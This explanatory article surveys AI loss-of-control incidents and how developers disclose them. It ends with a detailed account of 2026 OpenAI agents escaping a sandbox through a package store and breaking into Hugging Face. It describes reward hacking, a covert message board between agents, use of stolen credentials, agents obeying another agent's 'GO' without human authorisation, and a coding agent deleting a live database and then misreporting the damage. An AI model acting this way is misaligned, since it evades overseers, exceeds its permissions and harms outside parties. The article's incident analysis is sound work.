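# Loss-of-control incidents at AI developers and how they are reported

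## What loss of control means and how an AI incident unfolds

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. Writers apply the phrase to events ranging from a shopping assistant making a purchase nobody asked for to a machine that no government could switch off. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener worried about machines beyond human control in the early days of computing. Smaller failures became news in 2026, when AI models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached the computers of other organisations. In the best-known case, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, in July of that year.

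### The basic terms

An AI model is a program that learns from data instead of following rules that someone wrote. During training, the developer's software gives the model examples or exercises, scores the results and adjusts the model's internal numbers accordingly. A training run is one complete session of this process. For example, a model might attempt a hundred thousand programming exercises over several weeks and earn a point for each correct solution. In an evaluation, a developer or an outside tester gives the model tasks, such as two hundred questions from an accountancy exam, to measure what it can do or how it tends to behave.

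An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. If a user asks for the cheapest train to Leeds on Friday, an agent can open the booking site, compare the fares and, if its operator permits, buy the ticket, whereas a plain chatbot would only explain how to look for one. Because an agent's actions can affect real systems, developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep those actions away from other systems and the internet. For example, a developer could test an agent on a copy of a payroll system on a disconnected machine, where deleting every record would not affect anyone's wages.

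A model often writes reasoning text, called its chain of thought, before and between its actions. For the train journey, it might write, "The 7.40 is cheaper but involves a change, so check the connection first." Investigators value this text because it can indicate why an agent took a step, but it is not conclusive evidence. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that penalising a model for evading oversight can instead lead it to produce outputs that monitors fail to detect.

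Reward hacking means earning a high score by a route the task's designers did not intend. For example, a coding agent told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests. An impossible task is one that nobody can complete by permitted means, usually because its designers made a mistake, so an agent can get a high score on it only by reward hacking. An out-of-scope action is anything an agent does beyond what its operator authorised, whether or not it succeeds.

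### Strict, graded and loose definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment for policymakers, strictly defines loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The second condition excludes any misbehaving system that an engineer can easily shut down. Bengio and colleagues treat such scenarios as hypothetical and distinguish them from present-day cases of AI behaving in unintended ways. Loss of control would require a system capable of undermining human control, a tendency to use that capability harmfully, and a setting that gives the system the access to do so, all occurring together. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems showed early signs of the capabilities, but not at the necessary level. They made that judgement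 before the summer's incidents, so it cannot settle how to classify them.

The same work's glossary still uses an older definition, "no clear path to regaining control". So does *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which also counts cases where people passively cede control to machines. The older definition leaves it unclear whether a case still counts as loss of control if recovery is possible but extremely costly, while the newer one includes such cases. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that the difference between extremely costly and impossible recovery matters a great deal, because governments need a response plan for the first, but only earlier precautions help with the second.

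In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) propose three degrees of loss of control instead of a single threshold. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for a cost estimate. They then rated each on severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Deviation covers small, easily contained harms of up to about $1.4 billion, a limit they took from a US government threshold for national-level events and adjusted for inflation. Bounded Loss of Control covers great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost, and includes eight of the 12 scenarios. The other four are Strict Loss of Control, which means permanent catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. This use of "Strict" is much narrower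 than the Safety Report's definition.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that using one dollar estimate for both severity and persistence is a weakness in their method. It puts all 12 points on a single diagonal, so the chart has no place for an event that does little damage but resists every attempt to stop it. The lower boundary, which separates Deviation from loss of control, is still useful. An agent that wiped a company's live database despite an instruction to change nothing, and another that bought goods when the user had only asked for the cheapest option, are both Deviations. Stix and colleagues do not count these as loss of control, though they allow that some Deviations may be early warnings of it.

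Other definitions have a lower threshold. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as the point when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Read literally, this includes a model that cheats in a test, although the study covers only systems that seek power and resist correction.

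The press uses the term even more loosely. In November 2026 the Hindustan Times described loss-of-control incidents as cases where an AI system acts outside its intended rules, goals or oversight in a way that makes its actions hard to stop, steer or reverse. The same article quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who said that "significant loss of control events" were already happening and gave the July intrusion as his example. His point was that the agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure, which is a more serious claim than saying they broke a rule. OpenAI did get its systems back, but readers can't tell from the phrase "loss of control" whether that was "extremely costly".

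Two more recent proposals avoid some of this trouble by requiring less. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, proposes that control of an operation has failed when the responsible people cannot prevent, interrupt or contain consequential out-of-scope actions in the time the job allows. Three US agencies published voluntary practices on 16 October 2026 that use the term "control incident". According to another Eurasia Review opinion piece, *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, the term covers significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits on their task or on human oversight when neither an operator nor an adversary told them to. "Control incident" seems the better name for most of what happened in 2026, because it doesn't imply anything about whether anyone could regain control.

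### One event under several names

Suppose a developer evaluates an agent on bookkeeping. The task is impossible because it calls for a price list that somebody forgot to load into the sandbox. The agent finds a network connection that an engineer left open and reaches the ordering system of a real wholesaler. It gets in with a password the wholesaler never changed, copies a price list and hands in a perfect set of accounts. The next morning an engineer notices and ends the run within the hour.

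The event is not a loss of control under the Safety Report's definition, because one person regained control that morning with little effort. It is a Deviation on the Playbook's scale. It is a loss of control under the developer-centred definition, because the developer neither predicted nor steered the agent's route. A newspaper would probably also call it a loss of control, and could point out that the copying of the price list can't be undone.

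The wholesaler's security staff would see a break-in through a weak password. If they used the term "loss of control", they might mean something else by it. Stix and colleagues found that the term can refer to unauthorised access to personal data in cybersecurity, and to an aircraft's departure from its intended flightpath in aviation. The wholesaler could therefore truthfully report that it lost control of its customer records that night, even if the developer truthfully reported that it never lost control of its agent.

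How people describe an incident also affects how they fix it. Someone who sees a security failure closes the connection and changes the password, but that alone would leave the agent ready to try the next open connection. If they see a failure of alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and what people intend), they ask why the agent used the connection at all, and whether training had rewarded it for doing so. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded its July case was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

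### Incidents, near misses and staged tests

The wholesaler case is an incident because an out-of-scope action had an effect outside the permitted limits. If the wholesaler's system had refused the password, the case would have been a near miss, which is an out-of-scope action that did no harm but could have. The Hindustan Times describes a clear near miss that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026. An agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them.

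In a staged test, researchers create the temptation. The wholesaler is fictional, its server is inside the sandbox, and the purpose is to see whether the agent will break in. Staged tests are repeatable and harm no one, but they are weak evidence about ordinary use. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of behaviours relevant to loss of control, using models available up to mid-2025, and none scored high on whether its findings carry over to real deployment. They called the overall case for loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of likelihood. They add that researchers may be unable to run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous behaviours responsibly.

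Incidents are realistic by definition, but each happened only once, in conditions that weren't designed for study. A test can also turn into an incident partway through. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a cybersecurity evaluation with internet access deliberately enabled and some of the developers' safeguards disabled. Agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. According to Eurasia Review, one agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, so the attempt to insert the code was a near miss, but the run was also an incident because the agent used the false identities on a real person.

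### The stages of an incident

Computer security manuals divide incidents into stages. Gruetzemacher lists detection, verification, response and recovery for AI, and matches them to the standard US sequence, which begins with preparation and ends with lessons learned. Both lists are meant for the people responding to an incident, and neither has a separate step for telling anyone outside. Readers of public accounts need a longer list that includes this step. The example below applies the longer list to the bookkeeping agent, with invented dates.

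| Stage | What happens | Who holds the information |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | February: in training, the agent earns points by fetching missing files from any machine it can reach | The developer, in logs nobody has searched |
| First signal | 2 June: a monitor flags odd traffic from the sandbox; nobody opens the alert | The developer |
| Detection | 10 June, the morning after the break-in: an engineer reads the agent's record and recognises a real company's name | The developer; the wholesaler has a login it cannot explain |
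| Containment | 10 June: the engineer ends the run and closes the connection | The developer; the wholesaler's password still works |
| Notice to those affected | 12 June: the developer telephones the wholesaler | Both companies |
| Public disclosure | 1 July: the developer publishes a short statement | Everyone, as far as the statement goes |
| Investigation | July and August: staff rerun the task and search the training logs | The developer and any outsiders it admits |
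| Correction | September: the developer amends its statement, because the agent had reached two wholesalers | Whoever found the new evidence |

The loss of control began months before the break-in, and nobody could have dated its onset at the time. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem" for this reason. The first signals are also easiest to recognise afterwards, when someone rereads the alerts knowing what to look for. But this does not excuse every missed signal. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs before the July intrusion. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what the models can do.

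Either the developer or the affected party may detect an incident first. The affected party may see an intruder without knowing whose it is, as Hugging Face did when it published its notice on 16 July. OpenAI identified the models as its own five days later, according to The Record. To contain an incident, the developer can stop the agent, but only the affected party can change its passwords, and it will not know to do so until it notices the intrusion or is told. Containment can be quick when the developer controls the whole setting. The AI Security Institute stopped its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers on 28 July, according to Eurasia Review.

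The institute published its account on 4 August, seven days after detection. A disclosure lag means little unless its starting point is clear. The bookkeeping developer could count 21 days from detection or 22 from the break-in, and a critic could fairly count 29 from the unopened alert.

A post-mortem is the written account of what happened in an incident, why, and what will change. A root-cause investigation examines why the system misbehaved, including how training and working conditions produced the behaviour. A developer can publish a post-mortem without having done much root-cause investigation. Corrections follow because first accounts are usually incomplete. According to the blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face revised its account more than once, including on basic points such as how long the intrusion had lasted. Such revisions are not a sign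 of bad faith, because early notices have to go out before all the evidence is available.

The developer appears in the table's right-hand column at almost every stage. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers generally know more than outsiders about what data they trained on, what safety problems came up along the way and how their models did in internal evaluations, and that much of this information never leaves the company. Some of the secrecy protects legitimate trade interests. Outsiders cannot easily get the missing information by repeating the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and the companies also run internal systems more capable than anything they sell.

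The wholesaler can establish from its own logs that someone got in, when, and what they copied, but not that the intruder was an AI agent working on an impossible task or that training had rewarded such behavior since February. A near miss that never leaves the sandbox affects no outside company, so if the developer keeps quiet, nobody else has any reason to ask about it.

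## Early laboratory surprises and how they were told, 2016 to 2025

Long before 2026, developers told the public about odd behaviour by AI systems in their laboratories, although nobody required them to. They mostly reported it because it was instructive, in a blog post or a few lines of a research paper. When a released product misbehaved in front of its users, the developer had to say something but could still choose how much to explain.

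### Surprises inside the laboratory

The best-known early case appears in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. OpenAI had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever actions raise a score. People who play the game try to finish first, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the points would reflect the aim of finishing. Instead of finishing the race, the agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20 percent more than human players on average.

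This is reward hacking, and nobody lost control. Clark and Amodei used the boat to argue that designers often can't specify exactly what they want and fall back on something easier to measure. They explain the cause well but do not say how many training runs ended in the lagoon, or how anyone noticed. These omissions matter little in a cautionary tale, but other people later used it as a record. DeepMind (2020) attributed the circling to a "shaping reward", meaning extra points that make a task easier to learn, whereas OpenAI had attributed it to the game's ordinary scoring. The AI Incident Database, a public register, lists the case as "Post-deployment", although it was a laboratory experiment.

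A programming mistake at OpenAI caused a stranger case, which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues describe in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue a passage in a style that people liked. Human labellers picked the best of four continuations, and the team used these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score new text. GPT-2 then practised writing text that scored well. A model that chases such a score can drift into word strings that no longer resemble English, so the team subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original GPT-2:

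$$R = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

Here *x* is the opening passage, *y* is the continuation and *r* is the reward model's score. The fraction compares how likely the continuation is under the model in training (π) and under the original model (ρ), and β sets how much the difference counts. The penalty is large for gibberish that the model in training often writes but the original almost never would.

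While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues explain that this would usually produce incoherent text, presumably because reversing the whole of *R* also turns the penalty for drifting into a bonus. But the same bug also reversed the penalty's own sign, which cancelled the first reversal, so the penalty still kept the text fluent while the text people liked least earned the highest reward. Ziegler and colleagues do not print the faulty formula, but their description fits −*r* minus the usual penalty. The invented scores below show the effect, with a penalty of 4 for gibberish and none for the two fluent sentences.

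| Continuation | Score *r* | As intended | Whole reward reversed | Penalty reversed as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant sentence | 2 | **2** | −2 | −2 |
| Gibberish | −1 | −5 | **5** | −3 |
| Obscene but fluent sentence | −3 | −3 | 3 | **3** |

The labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model therefore soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The team was asleep during the training and found out only when it had finished. Ziegler and colleagues propose a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop it, so that a labeller could have halted the run. This suggests that the labellers could see the problem but had no way to stop it, though the paper doesn't record how many of them read the output or whether any complained. The paper covers the incident in one paragraph near the end,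 but explains the cause more clearly than several companies later did for incidents in products with millions of users.

OpenAI disclosed another case in 2024 in a system card, a developer's description of a new model's tests and risks. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's new ChatGPT o1 model 'cheated' on an impossible test*, the o1 model faced a hacking exercise whose target was not running, and it got the answer by working around the fault in an unintended way. Unlike the blackmail tests that developers published later, the exercise was not set up to tempt the model. Of all the early cases, this one most resembles the incidents of 2026, yet the OpenAI researcher Max Schwarzer presented it on X as one of the model's "best moments". He described the model breaking out of the machine that hosted it, while Tom's Guide described a move within one closed system, so a reader of both could not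 tell whether the model had escaped from anything.

### How a change of set-up became an emergency shutdown

Facebook's negotiating bots became much more famous than o1's workaround, but for something that did not happen. In 2017, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained pairs of agents to divide a total of five to seven books, hats and balls (*Deal or No Deal?*). Each agent had its own point values for the items, which the other could not see, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree. The team first trained a model to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then had it practise against a copy of itself to earn more points.

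When both copies learned from this practice, their messages drifted away from ordinary English, because the points depended on the deal and not on the wording. In response, the team let only one copy learn and kept the other fixed. They also had the learning copy train on the human dialogues again after every four rounds of updates. Their paper explains in one sentence why they kept the second copy fixed, mentioning "divergence from human language".

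Facebook went a little further in a blog post on 14 June 2017, saying that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating". The description was imprecise but defensible, and Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, later agreed that the bots had a simple language "in some sense". Journalists noticed the phrase at once. Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) quotes an Atlantic article that took "a buried line" in Facebook's report as a glimpse of the future of language.

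The story changed again on 14 July, when Fast Company's design site printed a short excerpt from the bots' dialogue. Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* quotes the key passage, in which the researchers realised that their bots were chattering in a new language, and "Then they stopped it." "It" could refer to the language, the experiment or the bots. Two weeks later the Inquisitr and Tech Times retold the story, the Indian news agency IANS picked it up from them, and British papers ran headlines about Facebook shutting its robots down.

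The timeline in Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI after bots invent own* (2017) shows that reports also changed the order of events. IANS placed the shutdown a few days after Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg quarrelled publicly about the dangers of AI in late July, but Facebook had published the work more than a month before the quarrel. The false date made the shutdown look like proof that Musk was right.

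The word "shutdown" had some basis. Lewis told Snopes, a fact-checking site, that the team had stopped the experiments in which the bots strayed from English and had changed the method, because it wanted bots that could talk to people. But there was no panic, and the project continued. He added that by the headlines' standard, researchers shut down AI every time they stop a job on a machine. The Fast Company writer also told fact-checkers that Facebook had reprogrammed the bots, and wondered whether that meant briefly shutting them down. Later headlines attributed the shutdown to fear, which no researcher had expressed.

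The researchers said nothing false, but Facebook's post left out two facts that could have countered the false version of the story. Other teams had often seen this kind of drift, and the only problem with it was that people couldn't follow it. Facebook issued no statement while the story spread. Dhruv Batra, who co-wrote the paper, replied on his own account on 31 July, 17 days after the Fast Company article, and called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". The paper also reports a more troubling result, that the agents had "learnt to deceive" by pretending to want a worthless item so that they could later give it up as a concession, but every headline in Newslaundry's timeline is about the language.

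Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, compares the 2017 story with reports that agents on Moltbook, a social network for bots, were asking for private channels away from humans. One researcher traced two of the three most viral screenshots to accounts marketing messaging apps, and found that the third showed a post that did not exist. Batra pointed out that the bots' training data probably included the coverage of his experiment. If so, the misreporting of that experiment may have helped to produce the behaviour that alarmed people in 2026.

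### Failures in front of users

Most public cases before 2026 were failures of a product's behaviour rather than losses of control. In these cases, a chatbot wrote things its maker didn't want, but the maker could change it or switch it off at any time.

Microsoft's Tay, released on Twitter in March 2016, was meant to chat like a young American woman. Within hours it was repeating users' racist and political remarks and then producing its own. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* records two explanations that Microsoft gave on consecutive days. On Thursday a spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills, which doesn't explain why the effort succeeded so quickly. On Friday Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised for the tweets and admitted that Microsoft had overlooked this kind of attack, but he did not describe the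 weakness that the users had exploited.

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chat insulted users and declared its love to a newspaper columnist. In a blog post about the product's first week, Microsoft wrote that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and it soon limited each conversation to five turns. The limit was a sensible way to contain the problem, but confusion does not explain why a search assistant would produce hostile or romantic messages. The post's cheerful tone also made the episode seem less serious than it was.

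In 2025 OpenAI gave two explanations of the same GPT-4o failure, which can be compared directly. On 25 April it released an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* the next day. In that post, OpenAI admitted that it had fallen short and promised better training and more guardrails. It also said that no single default personality could suit 500 million weekly users, which made the failure sound partly like a matter of taste.

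Three days later, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), in which it acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had started using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training, and said this had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Some of its testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because other tests and trials with users looked good. Willison (2025), a software developer who had called the first post "relatively thin", compared the second to a good outage post-mortem. The comparison seems fair, because someone who read only the first post would have blamed the training without learning that OpenAI had released the model despite a warning.

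xAI also gave two explanations in 2025, but for separate failures of its chatbot Grok. In May Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation, and promised to publish its prompts and monitor Grok around the clock. In July Grok praised Hitler. This time xAI apologised, blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours, and published some of the faulty instructions. The July account was more useful, since outsiders could read the instructions and judge whether they were a plausible cause. Both accounts placed the fault in something that people had put around the model, and neither named who had made or approved the change.

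The Replit case is different because the system took actions instead of only writing text. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the company's coding agent and had ordered a freeze on changes. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records of more than 1,200 executives. This was a real incident, though Stix and colleagues place such a deletion below their threshold for loss of control. Lemkin reported it on X, with screenshots. The agent's messages included an admission of fault and a claim that he could not restore the data, but he then restored it. An agent's explanation of its own conduct therefore needs checking like any other output. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, promised to separate test databases from live ones, and announced a post-mortem.

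### What the forms of telling left out

The anecdotes about the boat and the reversed sign explain causes precisely but give no dates for the onset or the discovery, so nobody can calculate a disclosure lag. They also come from a biased sample, because researchers probably publish surprises they fully understand more often than ones they never manage to explain.

The public apologies have the opposite weakness. Users had already seen the outputs and knew when they appeared, so companies had to be specific about dates but could be vague about causes. Microsoft attributed Tay's outputs to hostile users, and xAI attributed Grok's to an employee acting without authorisation. Both explanations may be true, but they let the companies say little about their own decisions.

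Developers time system cards to product launches. A surprise in testing can therefore go unpublished for months and then appear among dozens of other results on launch day, when readers are most interested in what the new model can do.

OpenAI's second account of GPT-4o's flattery came closest to a full post-mortem, and OpenAI published it after public criticism of the first. The amount of explanation seems to have depended more on how many people had seen the failure than on what it revealed about control. OpenAI published two posts in a week about the flattery, but covered a model that worked around the limits of its hacking test in a passage of a system card. Outsiders could check the flattery by talking to the chatbot, but only OpenAI had the full logs of the hacking test.

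## The companies' own accounts of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Like the o1 case, the July 2026 incident began in a hacking test that OpenAI ran on its own machines, but this time the agents broke into Hugging Face, which had its own logs. Hugging Face published its account first, and OpenAI then published its own in stages. The fullest version is OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, which it published alongside a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). CrowdStrike, a security firm that assisted OpenAI's lawyers, helped check the main findings.

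### Two months of warning signs

OpenAI ran an internal package store so that agents in its sandboxes could install software without direct internet access. The store was a server that downloaded software from the internet and passed copies to the sandboxes. It ran on Artifactory, a product of the software company JFrog. The store was a weak point because it could reach the internet, the agents could reach it, and many agents shared the same login.

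On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access to open them. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to make the package store fetch the files and failed, but the attempt left a file in the store. On 12 May, another agent was missing a protein database file, so it left a note in the store asking other agents to upload one. Agents that found such notes began to add their own, and the store became a message board. The shared login already let agents write files there, so they didn't need to break in.

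By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the store. That day, agents doing unrelated work found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had left exposed online. They used the tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face's platform and set up a relay there for their own web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity led to the July intrusion. But the activity was already an incident, because agents had used strangers' credentials to make changes on another company's platform.

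During this period, while the message board and the unintended internet route were both available, OpenAI was also training the research model that later did most of the damage. OpenAI calls it Internal Model 1 and never intended to release it. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the package store while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software.

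OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble on three occasions before the agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

| Signal | What staff did | Days before 11 July |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: an internal team sees an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response | About 46 |
| 27 June: a security tool flags agents scanning the internal network | Responders trace the scan to ExploitGym; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | 14 |
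| 5 July: an alert follows the package store's collapse under the agents' traffic | Responders find that agents control the store, rebuild it and tell JFrog; tests resume on 7 July | 6 |

The response to the 27 June alert is the hardest to excuse. Responders worked out that the agents were using the package store both to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the run continue. They may have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working as planned, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack.

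OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the 5 July outage and allowed the tests to resume were not aware of the message board or of what the agents' communication meant. But the company's responders had identified the board eight days before the outage.

They treated the problem as a security failure and closed the known flaws in the store, but nobody changed the agents' tendency to look for a way out. The rebuilt store came online early on 6 July, and agents reached the internet through it again just after midnight Universal Time on 8 July.

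OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the blog post, published the same day, that they "should have". The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than either phrase. It is probably right, but only if an earlier response had included finding out why the agents were cooperating. If staff had just stopped the 27 June run, fixed the store and started again, they would have done much the same as they did in July.

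### From the package store to Hugging Face

Later on 8 July, agents rebuilt the message board by writing their messages into folder names. On 9 July one of them tried to reach the internet directly, and when OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, it went through the package store instead. Agents also took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the public. The application ran a related hacking test, and it gave them a base outside OpenAI.

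The agents had inferred that Hugging Face might host answers to ExploitGym. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, another agent uploaded a dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers expose its passwords and keys. By the afternoon, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's machines. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one part of the system to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

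By the end of 13 July, agents had run code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and had copied four private code repositories. They had also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and staff messaging system. Agents running Internal Model 1 did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, repeated one of the break-ins and copied some private data into a public dataset.

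Hugging Face detected and removed the intruder, and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network. At 12:03 on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual use of the package store's credentials. Responders began to stop the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. During those hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained control of one of the machines that hosted the package store.

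On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because an intruder had used them. Hugging Face had also seen the address of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, one day after the two cases were linked, ten days after the first breach of Hugging Face, and 56 days after the agents first used Hugging Face's platform to store files.

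### Why the agents did it, in OpenAI's view

OpenAI's explanation begins with training. The company reviewed records of millions of task attempts and found that agents had earned rewards for breaking out of the limits set for them. For example, one agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the testing tool, copied the original and received full credit. Another had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a mock social media site that offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the underlying machine, changed the time and earned its reward. Each such success made similar behaviour more likely.

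OpenAI reports that this kind of probing became more common during one training run that contributed to Internal Model 1. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI had adjusted its monitors with hindsight to find these behaviours. This could inflate the totals, but is unlikely to produce a rise within a single run if the same monitor was used throughout. A more serious weakness is that OpenAI has not published a comparison with a model trained without the faulty rewards. The evidence makes OpenAI's explanation plausible, but doesn't show how much of the July behaviour came from this training.

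OpenAI also trained the model to work with other agents and to be persistent, which is useful when a solution exists but is hard to find. In ExploitGym, the agents rarely gave up, and the more reasoning effort OpenAI allowed them, the more often they joined the message board. OpenAI thinks the board grew out of a habit the agents had learned legitimately. Some training tasks gave them an official tool for delegating work to other agents, and they began to look for substitutes in tasks without one.

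The messages then changed what some agents did. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real systems and paused before running code on Hugging Face's machines. Another posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation, although no person had given any. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part, and one of them called the activity "clearly unethical". OpenAI chose these extracts, so they are not evidence of how common refusal was.

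The scoring gave the agents another motive for the attack. An agent passes an ExploitGym task by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. Most of the agents had already obtained the flag through a shortcut they worked out from the test's published code. But some had also read the paper describing the test, which said that a grader would check whether they had exploited the intended weakness. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the flag. OpenAI's version of the grader did not make this check, so the extra effort could not improve their scores.

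Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors point to another fault in the scoring. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, they argue that an agent that could not solve a task received the same failing grade whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. Cheating could therefore raise its grade but not lower it. OpenAI now plans to reward agents for recognising a broken task and stopping, which suggests that it accepts at least part of this criticism.

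OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Most of those events were not rare, though their combination may have been. More than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved by any model OpenAI had tried, and the ExploitGym paper had warned that some might be impossible. OpenAI had deliberately trained its models to be persistent. The message board had existed since May, and staff had noticed it twice.

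After the incident, OpenAI gave models ExploitGym tasks together with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT, and found that their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. This is the company's best evidence about how the models behave under normal operating conditions. However, OpenAI does not give the underlying rates, and it changed the instructions and software together, so nobody can tell which mattered more. Still, the result suggests that much of the danger came from running capable agents without protections OpenAI already had. It had deliberately left those protections off to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

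### What the ratio of 47 measures

OpenAI's case against impossible tasks rests mainly on one comparison. Before the incident, none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, which leaves 700 that at least one model had solved. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Dividing each group's share of the discussed tasks by the number of tasks in the group gives a ratio:

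$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a task that some model had solved. OpenAI does not say how many tasks the agents discussed, but the number does not affect the ratio. If they discussed 200, for example, they would have discussed 186 of the 198 unsolved tasks (94%) and 14 of the 700 others (2%). Because the 93% share is rounded, the true share could be anywhere between 92.5% and 93.5%, which would put the ratio between about 44 and 51.

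This association is too strong to be reasonably explained by chance. But the ratio counts tasks, not agents or break-ins, so it does not mean that an agent with an unsolved task was 47 times as likely to attack Hugging Face. The 198 tasks that were never solved are also not necessarily impossible, since a better model might solve some of them by permitted means.

Time spent working could explain much of the difference. Suppose an agent with a solvable task finishes in an hour, while an agent with an unsolved task keeps trying for two days. The second agent has 48 times as long to come across the board, so it would be far more likely to appear there even if failure didn't change its behaviour from one hour to the next. OpenAI found that participation rose with reasoning effort, which fits this explanation and the idea that agents become more reckless when stuck equally well. To distinguish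 between them, OpenAI would need to publish how often agents joined per hour of work for each group of tasks.

Either explanation gives developers a reason to remove broken tasks and to let agents stop, but removing those tasks may not be enough. Agents also discussed some tasks that models had solved, and people who use agents at work will sometimes ask for things that cannot be done.

### How the public account changed

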